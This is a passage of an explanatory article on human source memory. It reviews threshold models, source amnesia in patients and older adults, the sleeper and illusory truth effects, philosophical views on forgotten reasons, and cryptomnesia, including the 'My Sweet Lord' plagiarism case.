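Sanders and colleagues explain this as a shortcut in which people demand less evidence about the source when they remember the item well. Confidence is still somewhat informative, since students were surer overall of correct choices than of wrong ones. But if Anna tells half a dozen friends the closing day, she may become more certain that she read it in the paper simply because she now knows the fact better.

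### Does source memory fail completely?

The multinomial model is a threshold account, meaning it treats source memory as all or nothing. Anna either remembers that Tom read a tip or has to guess. Critics prefer a continuous account, based on signal detection theory, in which evidence about a source can be weak or misleading but is never entirely absent. Researchers have tested the two accounts' differing predictions in three main ways.

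The oldest test uses confidence ratings. Researchers plot how often people correctly say "A" against how often they wrongly say it, starting with their most confident answers and then adding less confident ones. The threshold account predicts a straight line because, if source memory is equally good for both sources, a greater willingness to guess "A" raises both rates by the same amount. In Anna's table, the gap between 184 and 84 would stay at 100 however often she guessed Tom. The continuous account predicts a curve because the evidence varies in strength and overlaps between the two sources.

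*A circular diffusion model of continuous-outcome source memory retrieval*, by Zhou, Osth and colleagues, describes how this test became inconclusive. Yonelinas found straight lines in 1999, but Slotnick and Dodson reanalysed his data in 2005 and found curves for the items that people had recognised most confidently. In 2010, Klauer and Kellen showed that a threshold model can also produce curves if people don't always give the same rating for the same memory state. *Signal detection and threshold models of source memory* likewise concludes that curves from confidence ratings cannot refute a threshold model.

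A second test asks people about the source of items they fail to recognise. Under the threshold model, they can only guess. Under the continuous account, they may do better, especially if they demand strong evidence before calling a word old, because they will then reject some words despite having useful information about the source. In *Source memory for unrecognized items*, Starns, Hicks and colleagues found that people who were told that only a quarter of the test words were old could identify the source of old words they had called new at a rate above chance.

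Malejka and Bröder (2015), in *No source memory for unrecognized items when implicit feedback is avoided*, noticed a flaw in the procedure. After a "new" answer, the source question appeared only if the word was really old, so people could tell that they had made a mistake and had a reason to try again. Malejka and Bröder tested 80 people, comparing this procedure with one that asked for the source of every word. The original result appeared only when the source question revealed that the word was old. In the matching group that was asked about every word, the data were 12 times more likely if people were guessing than if they had some source memory.

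Malejka and Bröder acknowledge that people may not try very hard to name the source of a word they think is new. Zhou and colleagues also cite a later experiment that tested recognition and source memory in separate blocks and did find a very small amount of source memory for unrecognised words.

The third test replaces the two sources with a circle. People see each word with a point on the circle and later try to mark the same point. If source memory has a threshold, some answers should cluster near the right place while the rest scatter evenly around the circle. If it is continuous, answers should spread out more widely as memory gets weaker. Harlow and Donaldson found the threshold pattern in 2013, but some of the scattered answers might have been for words that people did not recognise at all. Zhou and colleagues took recognition into account, analysed response times as well as errors,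 and still found that a threshold explained the answers better. Some of the scattered answers may be real memories of where a different word appeared, rather than guesses.

On balance, these results make a threshold a reasonable approximation for source memory, although memories above it may still vary in quality. But a threshold doesn't settle how to score a test. The multinomial model above assumes that people sometimes also remember the source of an item they recognise. Cooper and colleagues compare it with a version in which one process retrieves the item and its source together, and another provides only a sense of familiarity when the first fails.

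In Anna's case, the first process would work for 40% of the tips, and familiarity for two thirds of the rest. If an injury halved the first figure to 20% but did not affect familiarity, she would recognise 73% of the tips instead of 80%. Fitting the original model to her answers would then give lower values for both D and d, while fitting the alternative would indicate damage only to the process that retrieves sources. In a simple test with two sources, both versions fit her answers equally well.

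## Source amnesia: the fact stays, the source is lost

Some real patients resemble the imagined Anna, whose injury halved her memory for sources. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder associated with alcoholism. A few minutes after he read her a story, she could give some of its details, but she denied that he had read her anything and said the idea had just occurred to her. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan cite her in *Retrieval without Recollection* (1984) as an early case of source amnesia, in which someone remembers a fact but not where they learned it.

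Some psychologists take such cases as evidence that facts and sources depend on separate memory systems. The main alternative explanation is that sources may just be harder to remember than facts, so people with weak memories lose the source first.

### What counts as source amnesia

Source amnesia differs from ordinary forgetting, in which the person forgets the fact too, and from source misattribution, in which the person names the wrong source. It also differs from never having noticed the source. If Anna overheard the remark about Mondays in a crowded café without noticing who was speaking, she never formed a memory of the source.

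When someone can't name a source, an observer can't tell whether they forgot it or never noticed it. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling people beforehand to remember who said what. They can also retest people with better cues, as Symeonidou and Kuhlmann did by playing back both voices. If people then do better, they must have stored something about the source, but a lack of improvement leaves both explanations possible.

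In the 1984 experiments, Schacter and colleagues defined source amnesia slightly differently. Two experimenters taught people facts. Someone who remembered that one of the two had told them a fact, but picked the wrong experimenter, showed "source forgetting". Someone who recalled the fact but attributed it to guesswork or to a source outside the experiment, such as the radio, showed "source amnesia". This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes both people who name no source and people who name a wrong one.

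### Facts learned under hypnosis

The term "source amnesia" comes from Evans and Thorn (1966), who read three obscure facts to people under hypnosis. *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging* (Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues, 1991) reports that some of these people could later recall one or more of the facts but not that the experimenter had told them. In the best-known example from this line of research, people knew that an amethyst turns yellow when heated but not how they knew it.

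Kihlstrom, Evans and colleagues list several studies in which hypnotised people performed differently on memory tests from people told to fake hypnosis and amnesia. This makes it less likely that hypnotised people who hear a suggestion to forget are just pretending. But Kihlstrom and colleagues also cite evidence that the memories survive, so the hypnotised people had probably not lost the source for good. Hypnosis therefore shows that a fact can come to mind without its source, but this is little evidence about whether the brain stores the two separately.

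### Matching patients with healthy people

Brain damage offers a stronger test. In 1981 Schacter, Tulving and Wang studied a young man with a severe memory disorder after a head injury. They asked him obscure questions, such as who holds the record for shaking hands (Theodore Roosevelt), and told him the answers. Twenty minutes later he knew more than half of the answers, but he remembered the source of only 11% of those. For the rest, he usually said he had guessed or had read the answer in a newspaper or magazine. A healthy person of similar background remembered the source of every answer they got right.

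A general weakening of memory can look like a selective loss of source memory. Suppose Anna has ten memories, with strengths from 1 to 10. She can state a fact if its strength is at least 4, and name its source if its strength is at least 7, so she knows seven facts and the sources of four of them. If an illness takes 3 points off every memory, she will know four facts and the source of one. The share of her remembered facts that come with a source drops from 57% to 25%, although the illness weakened every memory by the same amount.

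The usual remedy is to compare patients with healthy people who remember equally few facts. If the strength of a memory determines recall of both the fact and its source, then a healthy person whose memories have faded until they know four facts in ten should also remember only about one source.

Schacter and colleagues made this comparison in 1984. They taught people invented facts that nobody could have learned elsewhere, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. Eight patients with severe memory disorders sat between two experimenters, who asked each question again after one or four other questions. In a second experiment, 24 students heard a longer list and took a test either 20 minutes or a week later. Both groups also answered questions about well-known facts, so that "school" or "television" would sometimes be a sensible source to name. The table's three right-hand columns show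 how people explained the facts they recalled.

| | Facts recalled | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Neither experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients, moments later** | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| **Students, 20 minutes later** | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| **Students, a week later** | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

Students tested after a week recalled about as many facts as patients tested after a few questions. The students often mixed up the two experimenters, but they nearly always knew that one of them had supplied the fact. The patients failed to realise that an experimenter had told them the fact more than six times as often as the students did. If memory for a fact and memory for its source depended on a single memory strength, groups that recalled about as many facts would not differ this much in remembering the source.

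The patients' 39% includes cases in which they named a wrong source. One woman correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats, and said she knew this from a newspaper article. Patients invented a source in 30% of the cases that make up the 39%. In the other 70%, they said they had guessed or worked the answer out. So strict source amnesia affected at most about 27% of the facts they recalled, and less if "I worked it out" counts as naming oneself as the source.

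The comparison has problems because the patients recalled only 76 facts between them, were much older than the students, and took a different kind of test. The students could also have inferred the right setting, since they were unlikely to have heard anywhere else that Jane Fonda refuses to eat chicken. The test included some questions about invented facts that nobody had taught, to discourage such inferences, but a student who remembered nothing about the source might still have guessed "one of the experimenters" far more often than a patient would. The multinomial models that could separate such guessing from memory came several years later.

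A patient who says "I guessed" may not fully know the fact either. The word "fireman" may have come to mind only because the patient had heard it a minute earlier, much as a recently heard word is easier to complete from a few letters. Lucky guesses don't explain the correct answers, since patients guessed right only eight times when they first heard a question, and the experimenters then substituted another answer. But producing the right word is a rather weak form of knowing a fact, so "the fact stays" is an oversimplification.

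Shimamura and Squire (1987) taught obscure facts to amnesic patients and compared the patients with one another. Those who most often forgot where they had learned a fact were not generally the ones who forgot the most facts, which suggests that the two losses don't come from the same weakness.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

Frontal lobe damage may help explain why some patients lose sources and others do not. In the 1984 experiment, Schacter and colleagues ranked the eight patients on two tests that people with such damage find difficult: sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing, and listing words that begin with a given letter. Poor performance went with more source amnesia (a correlation of 0.74), but its correlation with the number of facts recalled was weaker and not statistically reliable (0.34). These results are tentative because there were only eight patients and nobody had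 planned the analysis in advance.

*Memory, amnesia, and frontal lobe dysfunction* (Schacter, 1987) reviews other evidence for the same conclusion. Squire had people study two lists of sentences and later say which list each sentence came from. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who often have frontal damage, did worse than healthy people who recognised equally few sentences. Patients with amnesia after electroconvulsive therapy did not do worse, and neither did a man with damage to the thalamus, deep in the brain.

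In another experiment that Schacter reviews, Huppert and Piercy showed people pictures on two days and then asked when they had seen each one. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome answered "today" for 36% of the pictures they had seen once that day, and for 36% of those they had seen three times the day before. For healthy people the figures were 68% and 9%. The patients seem to have gone by how strong a picture felt, with three showings yesterday feeling about as strong as one showing today. Huppert and Piercy didn't report how well people recognised the pictures, so generally poor memory might have explained the patients' answers. But other researchers later found that healthy people tested after a long delay could still tell the days apart better than the patients.

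All of these patients had amnesia as well as signs of frontal damage. Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire (1989) tested people with frontal lobe damage but no amnesia. About a week after learning a set of obscure facts, the patients recalled the facts roughly as well as healthy people did but made more mistakes about where they had learned them. This is closer to a pure loss of source memory than anything in the earlier studies.

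In the 1984 study, however, Schacter and colleagues also tested four people who did as badly on the card-sorting test as the amnesic patients but whose memory was not severely impaired. After half an hour they recalled only 17% of the facts, yet they never attributed a recalled fact to anything outside the experiment. This counts against the weak-memory explanation, since they recalled fewer facts than the amnesic patients did. But it also means that frontal problems alone were not enough to produce source amnesia, at least after half an hour. The evidence is limited, since it comes from four people who recalled only a handful of facts, and the longer delay in the later study may explain why its results differed.

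### Ageing, and a problem with matching

Older people often have trouble remembering where they learned something, and there are many more healthy older people than amnesic patients to test. McIntyre and Craik (1987) ran two of the early experiments. In one, people heard or saw the answers to trivia questions, and older people were worse than younger people at remembering which. In the other, two people told participants invented facts, and a week later the older participants showed considerable source amnesia. But they also recalled fewer of the facts, so the result could reflect generally weaker memory.

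In 1991, Schacter and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching fact recall. Forty people aged 60 to 81 and 40 aged 17 to 30 twice watched a video in which a man and a woman read out 40 invented facts. Half saw the readers take turns irregularly, and half saw each reader read long blocks. Another 20 older people watched the irregular version four times, to raise their fact recall to the younger group's level. The table shows average scores from tests after two minutes and two hours.

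| | Facts recalled, older / younger | Right source for recalled facts, older / younger |
|---|---|---|
| **Long blocks** | 80% / 75% | 64% / 78% |
| **Irregular turns** | 59% / 78% | 71% / 82% |
| **Irregular turns, older group sees video four times** | 81% / 78% | 80% / 82% |

With long blocks, older people recalled slightly more facts than young people but fewer sources. With irregular turns, once extra viewings had made fact recall equal, the difference in source memory disappeared. Schacter and colleagues argue that source questions can't simply be harder, because older people would then have done worse on them with irregular turns too.

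One weakness of this argument is that the older people who caught up on sources had seen and heard each reader twice as often as the young had. The extra viewings were meant to make the facts easier to remember, but they presumably made the sources easier to remember too. Whenever both age groups saw the video the same number of times, the older people were worse at sources. So the last row of the table can't show that difficulty is irrelevant. The first row remains the best evidence for a selective loss, because the two groups there matched on facts without extra viewings.

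In *Source Memory*, Schacter, Osowiecki and colleagues (1994) found that older people had poorer source memory whether a task drew their attention to the speaker or to the fact. Participants heard 32 facts, each spoken by a different person whose photograph appeared on a screen. Some rated how likeable each speaker looked, while others rated how believable each fact was. Giving each fact its own speaker ruled out the possibility that older people only struggle when they have to connect dozens of facts with the same two people.

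*Specific and partial source memory* distinguishes knowing roughly who said something (a woman, say) from knowing exactly who. When older and younger people did equally well on the rough question, the older people showed no additional loss on the exact one. The exact question is harder, so they should have fallen behind on it if older people simply did worse as questions got harder.

### Does this mean separate systems?

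Losing source memory while fact memory stays normal is a single dissociation, which a difference in difficulty can always produce. A double dissociation, in which one group has trouble with sources but not facts and another has trouble with facts but not sources, is stronger evidence that the two kinds of memory are separate. If remembering sources were just a harder version of remembering facts, nobody who could remember sources should have trouble with facts.

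Glisky, Polster and Routhieaux (1995) looked for this pattern in healthy older people. They grouped participants by their scores on two sets of tests, one meant to reflect how well the frontal lobes work and the other how well the medial temporal lobes (the region around the hippocampus) work. The participants then heard sentences in different voices. Those with low frontal scores remembered the sentences normally but were worse at remembering the voices. Those with low medial temporal scores were worse at remembering the sentences but not the voices.

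A single scale of difficulty can't easily explain this result. But pencil-and-paper tests measure the brain only indirectly, and patients with brain damage show a less symmetrical pattern. *Control the source* summarises earlier work in which frontal damage impaired source memory with little or no effect on item memory, while medial temporal damage impaired both. This asymmetry makes sense, because it is hard to see how someone could remember who told them a fact they had forgotten.

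The frontal half of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. In a recognition test, the person sees the item, which acts as a strong cue. A source question offers two or more plausible answers, so the person has to search their memory and choose between them. *Control the source* suggests that this is why source memory relies more on part of the left frontal lobe. On this view, facts and sources can be stored together, and people with frontal damage have difficulty searching their memory and checking what they find. This fits well with the idea that people work out sources from the qualities of their memories.

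Later experiments from the same laboratory support something like this. In *Source Memory in Older Adults*, Glisky, Rubin and Davidson found that among older people, only those with low frontal scores had poor source memory. The deficit went away when these people had to think, while learning, about how each item related to its setting. An instruction presumably could not restore a missing memory system. In a 2008 study, *Do Young and Older Adults Rely on Different Processes in Source Memory*, item and source memory were correlated in young people but not in older ones. This also suggests that older people need extra effort to connect the two, not that everyone stores them in different places.

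Correlations in small groups of older people are weak evidence either way. *Relations between source amnesia and frontal lobe functioning in older adults* (1990) tested only 24 people, and found that source amnesia was related to age, word fluency and some card-sorting scores, but not to how many facts they recalled. Cooper and colleagues compared scoring models and showed that the same answers can look like damage to both abilities or to just one, depending on which model researchers fit.

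The single-strength explanation is probably wrong. Too many groups with equal fact memory differ in source memory, and the double dissociation is hard to explain with a single strength. But these findings support separate processes much more than separate stores. Learning a source requires connecting it with the fact, and naming it later requires a search and a judgement. Either step could fail even if facts and sources were kept in the same store.

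### What people do with facts that have lost their sources

Source memory helps people decide what to ignore. Jacoby, Kelley and colleagues (1989) showed this in *Becoming Famous Overnight*. People read a list of made-up or unknown names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and learned that nobody on it was famous. They then judged whether various names were famous. Right after reading the list, they were less likely to call a listed name famous than a new unknown name, but a day later they were more likely to do so.

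The design is clever because the name's familiarity and its source point to opposite answers. Someone who remembers seeing Sebastian Weisdorf on the list knows that he isn't famous, but someone who only finds the name familiar may conclude that he is. Dywan and Jacoby (1990) found the same error in older people, and Schacter and colleagues list it among the everyday problems caused by poor source memory, along with telling someone the same story twice.

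The sleeper effect is a similar phenomenon in persuasion. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles attributed to either a trustworthy or a dubious source. An article on atomic submarines, for example, came from either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, people were much more persuaded when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because people had become more sympathetic to claims from sources they distrusted. Kelman and Hovland (1953) found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back, which suggests that they still remembered it at least partly but had stopped connecting it with the message.

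Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and in 1974 Gillig and Greenwald asked in a paper's title whether it was time to lay it to rest. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) suggests that the effect is real but depends on the conditions. People became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned after reading it that the source was unreliable.

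That last condition matters because people who already distrust a source may dismiss each argument as they read it, and forgetting the source later does not make those arguments more convincing. If they learn that the source is unreliable only afterwards, they have already taken in the arguments, and only a separate memory of that unreliability keeps them from being persuaded. So forgetting a source restores a belief only if the person had already absorbed the message.

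The illusory truth effect is the tendency to believe statements more after hearing them repeatedly. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate plausible but little-known statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students' confidence rose for statements that appeared each time, whether true or false, but not for statements that appeared only once. One explanation is that people forget they saw a statement in an earlier session and, because it feels familiar, assume they learned it elsewhere.

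Forgetting the source can't fully explain why familiar statements seem truer, because the effect also appears within a single session, when people have had little time to forget anything. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) even found it for statements that contradicted things people knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) offer a better account. In their experiments, people heard statements in voices they knew to be truthful or untruthful. Familiarity made statements seem truer whichever voice had spoken them. Remembering a truthful voice added to this effect, while remembering an untruthful one worked against it. People who forget that a source was untruthful therefore lose a memory that would have counteracted the effect of familiarity.

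### Harman on forgetting one's reasons

With such costs, it may seem irrational to keep a belief after forgetting where it came from. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that it usually isn't. He considers two rules for giving up a belief:

- Give up a belief whenever you can no longer connect it with an adequate justification.
- Give up a belief whenever you positively think that your reasons for it were no good.

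Under the stricter rule, people would have to abandon nearly everything they know, since hardly anyone remembers why they believe that Columbus sailed in 1492. Keeping better records wouldn't solve this, because the reasons recorded for each belief would be further beliefs that need records of their own. People have limited memory and limited time to search it, so Harman thinks they should avoid cluttering their minds with these records. He accepts the more permissive rule. Anna can go on believing that the restaurant closes on Mondays, even if she doesn't remember who told her, as long as she has no reason to think it came from a bad source.

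Harman's example is a student called Karen, who hears that an aptitude test shows she is good at science and music but bad at history and philosophy. She concludes, among other things, that the history course she did well in must have been easy. A few days later she learns that the results belonged to someone else. Under Harman's rule, she should give up her new beliefs if she realises that they rest on someone else's results, but she may keep them if she has lost track of what they rest on.

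A rule to drop beliefs from bad sources is useful only if people can tell which beliefs those are. Suppose Anna learns that the local paper invented half of its restaurant listings. She should doubt whatever she read there, but she can only do that if she remembers reading it there. In 1999 the philosopher Alvin Goldman raised a related problem, using the example of a woman who believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she read it. It seems to matter whether she read it in a serious newspaper or a tabloid, even though she can no longer tell which it was.

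Harman could reply that people can't be blamed for failing to use a record they don't have, and that discredited sources are too rare to justify storing the records. He may be right about full justifications, but a source is much shorter. It can be just "Tom" or "the paper", and "someone I don't trust" would often be enough. The sleeper effect also suggests that forgetting sources can lead people to accept the very claims they had good reason to reject. So Harman's argument shows that people shouldn't try to remember every reason, but not that they lose little by forgetting sources.

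### Mahr and Csibra on convincing other people

Facts are useful without their sources, but Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra (2018) propose in *Why Do We Remember?* that remembering particular episodes helps people justify their claims to others. Anna can plan her week around the closing day without remembering the lunch where Tom told her about it. She needs that memory when her sister says, "Are you sure? I thought they opened every day." By answering that Tom told her, Anna gives her sister a reason to believe it and makes Tom partly responsible if it turns out to be wrong. If she had seen the locked door herself, she could claim more authority.

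Mahr and Csibra argue that episodic memory serves largely to support claims about past events, such as who promised what and who owes whom. People frequently disagree about these things, and often they can settle the disagreement only by pointing to a specific event. On their account, remembering an episode involves representing both what happened and how one knows it happened. This would explain why people often don't mind losing the sources of facts that no one is likely to dispute.

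Research on scrub jays raises an objection to Mahr and Csibra's proposal. Clayton and Dickinson (1998) found that these birds, which hide food, remember what they hid, where, and how long ago. They search for worms when the worms are still fresh and for peanuts when they are not, yet they don't argue with one another about the past. Mahr and Csibra can answer that the jays remember events without any sense of how they know about them, and that this sense is what the proposal is meant to explain. That seems fair, although it makes the proposal narrower than their paper's title suggests.

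A more serious objection is that people need to know how they know things even when there is nobody to convince. If Anna walks to the restaurant on a Thursday and finds it closed, she will want to remember that Tom was her source so that she can take his next tip less seriously, whether or not she ever tells anyone. She might lower her opinion of Tom without recalling the lunch, but she would still have to connect the bad tip with him somehow, and that connection is a source memory. Source memory may well help people convince others, but it is much less clear that this is the main reason they have it.

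## Cryptomnesia: an old idea taken for a new one

People who forget where they learned a fact usually still know that they learned it somewhere. But in cryptomnesia, people mistake someone else's idea for their own, or an old idea for a new one. For example, Anna might present Tom's plan for her sister's birthday dinner as her own. Tom may suspect her of taking credit on purpose, but she believes she came up with it.

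Psychologists also call cryptomnesia unconscious or inadvertent plagiarism. Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) reviewed two decades of research in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* and judged the source monitoring framework the most plausible explanation. The framework explains some experiments better than others, partly because it is hard to show that an earlier idea influenced a later one.

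### Three conditions

An idea is a case of cryptomnesia if it meets three conditions:

1. The person came across the idea before.
2. That encounter influenced what they have now produced.
3. They sincerely believe that the idea is new, or that they were the one who first had it.

If Anna never heard Tom's suggestion and thought of the dinner herself, she has rediscovered the idea independently, and the first condition fails. The case is harder if she heard Tom and forgot, but would have picked the restaurant anyway because it is the only good one near her sister's flat. The first and third conditions hold, but Tom's suggestion made no difference, so this is still rediscovery. An observer could not tell it apart from cryptomnesia without knowing what Anna would have proposed if Tom had kept quiet.

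Deliberate copying fails only the third condition. If Anna remembers perfectly well that the plan was Tom's, she is just taking the credit.

Repeating one's own idea can meet all three conditions. If Anna thought of the dinner in March, forgot about it, and in June believes she is thinking of it for the first time, she has mistaken her own old idea for a new one. Déjà vu is roughly the opposite, since a new situation feels familiar.

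Telling someone news that they told you is a borderline case. Taylor (1965), in *Cryptomnesia and Plagiarism*, calls this "partial cryptomnesia", because the person remembers both the news and the earlier conversation but not that one came from the other. Anna would do this if she recommended the restaurant to Tom. By the three conditions, this is ordinary forgetting of a source, because she knows she heard about the restaurant from somebody.

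### From a medium to a memory error

The Swiss psychologist Théodore Flournoy introduced the word "cryptomnesia" around 1900 in his study of Hélène Smith, a medium in Geneva whose real name was Catherine-Élise Müller. In her trances she described a past life as an Indian princess and visits to Mars. Flournoy thought that much of this came from things she had read or heard and then forgotten, reworked by her imagination. He found some of her Indian history in an old French book held in Geneva's libraries, but he couldn't show that she had ever opened it.

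According to Taylor, people at first assumed that such hidden memories could surface only in altered states like trance. "Cryptomnesia" later came to cover memories that appear in ordinary consciousness but aren't recognised as memories. Carl Jung thought that writers who unknowingly draw on such memories typically repeat the general course of a story, along with some unimportant details, in different words. Unintended word-for-word copying seems to be rare. Taylor examined two possible cases and concluded that in one, someone had probably copied out a poem and filed it among the wrong papers.

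### "My Sweet Lord"

The best-known legal case concerns George Harrison, formerly of the Beatles. The company that owned Ronald Mack's 1962 song "He's So Fine" claimed that Harrison had plagiarised it in "My Sweet Lord" (1970). Judge Owen ruled on the claim in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976).

"He's So Fine" consists mainly of a three-note phrase (sol-mi-re) sung four times, followed by a five-note phrase (sol-la-do-la-do) sung four times. The five-note phrase includes a grace note, a quick ornamental note, the second time it is sung. "My Sweet Lord" has the first phrase four times and the second three times, with a different passage of about the same length in place of the fourth. It has the same grace note in the same place, and the harmonies are identical. Neither phrase was new, but all the experts agreed that the pattern was highly unusual. Harrison's own expert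 said he had never come across it elsewhere.

Harrison told the court that he slipped away from a press conference in Copenhagen and began playing two alternating guitar chords, fitting the words "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" to them. The rest of his group joined in, and he developed the idea over the following week. They went to a London studio to record it with the singer Billy Preston. Harrison couldn't remember how the melody reached its final form there. He agreed that Preston might have come up with the three-note phrase, but thought it equally possible that he himself had sung it in the dressing room. He was also unsure how the grace note got in.

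Owen ruled against Harrison. He didn't think Harrison had copied deliberately, but concluded that the combination of sounds had pleased Harrison because it had already "worked in a song his conscious mind did not remember". Subconscious copying is still infringement under American law, and an appeals court upheld the ruling.

The first condition was never in doubt, because Harrison knew of "He's So Fine". The song had spent seven weeks among Britain's top hits in 1963, and on 1 June it was at number 12 while a Beatles song was at number 1.

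The second condition is very likely met too. Two songwriters could easily arrive at the same three notes, but using the same sequence with the same small ornament in the same place would be quite a coincidence. The ornament, a grace note, is the kind of unimportant detail Jung had in mind. It is less clear whose memory was involved, since Preston also knew the older song and may have supplied part of the melody. Owen treated Harrison as the composer and considered the question legally immaterial.

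The evidence could not settle the third condition. Owen questioned Harrison at length and became convinced that neither Harrison nor Preston had realised what they were using. It seems unlikely that someone knowingly copying a number-one hit would have kept even the grace note. But the finding rests largely on what Harrison said about his own mind, and he had a great deal to lose. No one had much reason to test it further, because the verdict would have been the same either way.

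### The standard experiment

In a laboratory, researchers can at least know what people have heard. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on cryptomnesia in 1989, and most later researchers have used versions of their procedure:

1. A group of people take turns naming members of a category, such as sports, and try not to repeat one another.
2. In the recall-own task, each person writes down only the answers that they gave themselves.
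3. In the generate-new task, each person writes down further answers that nobody in the group has given, including themselves.

People plagiarised between 3% and 9% of the time. In the recall-own task, this meant listing someone else's answer as their own. In the generate-new task, it meant offering an answer from the earlier session as new.

Brown and Murphy required people to give as many answers in the recall-own task as they had originally produced. As Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) explain in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, people might then give answers that they suspect or even know were somebody else's. For example, someone who gave four answers but remembers only three must still write down a fourth. Knowingly giving somebody else's answer wouldn't be a sincere mistake, so the third condition can fail in the laboratory as well as in court. Many later experiments let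 people leave blanks, which makes such answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### How much would happen by chance?

Even when someone sincerely believes a repeated answer is new, the earlier session may not have influenced it. Many people asked to name a sport will say football, whether or not they heard someone say it yesterday.

To estimate how often this happens, Brown and Murphy had other people take the test without attending a first session, and scored their answers as though they had attended one. Lange and Hollins (2017), in *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism*, note that these people still made "source errors" at a high rate, although they had no source to forget. Brown and Murphy reported that real participants plagiarised more often than expected by chance on both tasks, and later studies have repeatedly found the same. But it is difficult to say how much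 of any particular error rate comes from memory.

One difficulty is that people who attended the session know what to avoid. Suppose that when someone who wasn't there thinks of 100 sports, 30 are ones the group had already named. Suppose people who did attend also think of 30 such sports in every 100, but recognise 20 of them and leave them out. Of the 80 sports they write down as new, 10 are old, a plagiarism rate of 12.5%. But they would have thought of those 10 even without the session, and only failed to notice that someone had already said them.

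Now suppose the session did have an influence, and 40 of every 100 sports that come to mind are old ones. If people again recognise and leave out two thirds of the old ones, about 13 remain among 73 answers, a rate of 18%. This is still well below the 30% from people who were never there. So a plagiarism rate above zero doesn't prove that the session influenced anyone, and a rate below the absent group's doesn't rule it out. Only a rate above the absent group's would be strong evidence by itself.

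Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for answers that two people would rarely think of independently. Tenpenny and colleagues (*In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism*, 1998) had participants read and make up fictitious members of some categories. Other researchers have asked for unusual uses for a brick or ways to improve a university.

A better approach, where possible, is to compare ideas that differ only in what happened to them after the first session. If the experimenter assigns the ideas to two sets, coincidence should affect both equally. If people then plagiarise one set more than the other, the difference shows the effect of what the experimenter did, even if nobody can say which particular errors it caused.

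### What makes people plagiarise more

In Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner", instead of a group, to find words in four word-search puzzles. They then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. Part of this may be chance, since a puzzle contains a limited number of words and the easy ones stand out to everyone. But that wouldn't explain why the rate also depended on how long people waited before the test and how thoroughly they had processed the words.

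Richard Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks (1997) asked small groups for ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to think of four new ideas on each topic. People plagiarised less when the researchers directed their attention to where their ideas were coming from. This suggests that they often had the information they needed to avoid the mistake but didn't use it. People working hard to think of new ideas may not stop to ask whether they heard them the week before.

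In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999) report three studies in which people's tendency to take others' answers for their own depended on how similar the sources were, on distraction, and on the setting in which they tried to remember. People plagiarised more from a partner of the same sex than from one of the other sex, and more when they recalled alone than with the partner in the room. The source monitoring framework would predict the first result, since more similar sources should leave more similar memories. The second could be due more to politeness than to memory, because people may be reluctant to claim an idea they are unsure is theirs in front of the person who might have had it.

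Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism*, tested both effects again. They too found more source errors between partners of the same sex. A partner's presence didn't change which ideas came to mind, but it changed how readily people reported them as the ones they were looking for. Both effects disappeared when people had to recall their own and their partner's ideas at the same time, which kept them aware of the other source. The result resembles Lindsay and Johnson's finding that eyewitnesses stop making certain errors when they are asked about the source.

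In a thesis on plagiarism in music, Rainsford (2017) argues that if musicians borrow tunes simply because they have heard them before, strengthening their memory of the source will not prevent this. She suggests that lawmakers may therefore need to reconsider how far to hold musicians responsible for unconscious plagiarism, which the law currently treats like any other infringement.

### Two tasks, two mistakes

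People who plagiarise in the recall-own task usually know that the idea came up last week but are wrong about who had it. In the generate-new task, people who plagiarise have failed to notice that the idea is old. Harrison's case resembles the generate-new task because he was trying to write a new song. The recall-own task is closer to an argument between two colleagues about who first suggested something.

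Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, found that working on another person's idea affects the two tasks differently. In their first experiment, groups of four people thought of novel uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each person then did one of the following with each idea:

- wrote down three improvements that would make them more likely to use it themselves
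- wrote down three improvements that would make an older adult more likely to use it
- imagined it, and rated how easy it was to picture and how well it would work
- nothing.

Each treatment was applied to a quarter of the ideas, with equal numbers from each member of the group. A week later, people tried to recall their own original ideas and were allowed to leave blanks. They then tried to think of new ones. A second experiment used ideas for improving student life and the city. In all, 56 students completed the two experiments. The table shows what share of the ideas people recalled as their own came from someone else.

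| What people had done with the idea | Uses for objects | Student life and the city |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| **Imagined it** | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| **Improved it for themselves** | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| **Improved it for an older adult** | 36.2% | 41.1% |

Improving an idea more than doubled the rate of plagiarism in the first experiment and raised it by about half in the second. These rates understate the change, because people also recalled more of their own ideas after working on them. In the first experiment, the average number of plagiarised ideas per person rose from 0.26 to about 1.4.

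In the generate-new task, improving ideas did not increase plagiarism. In the first experiment, people were less likely to offer some of the improved ideas as new than ideas they had not improved.

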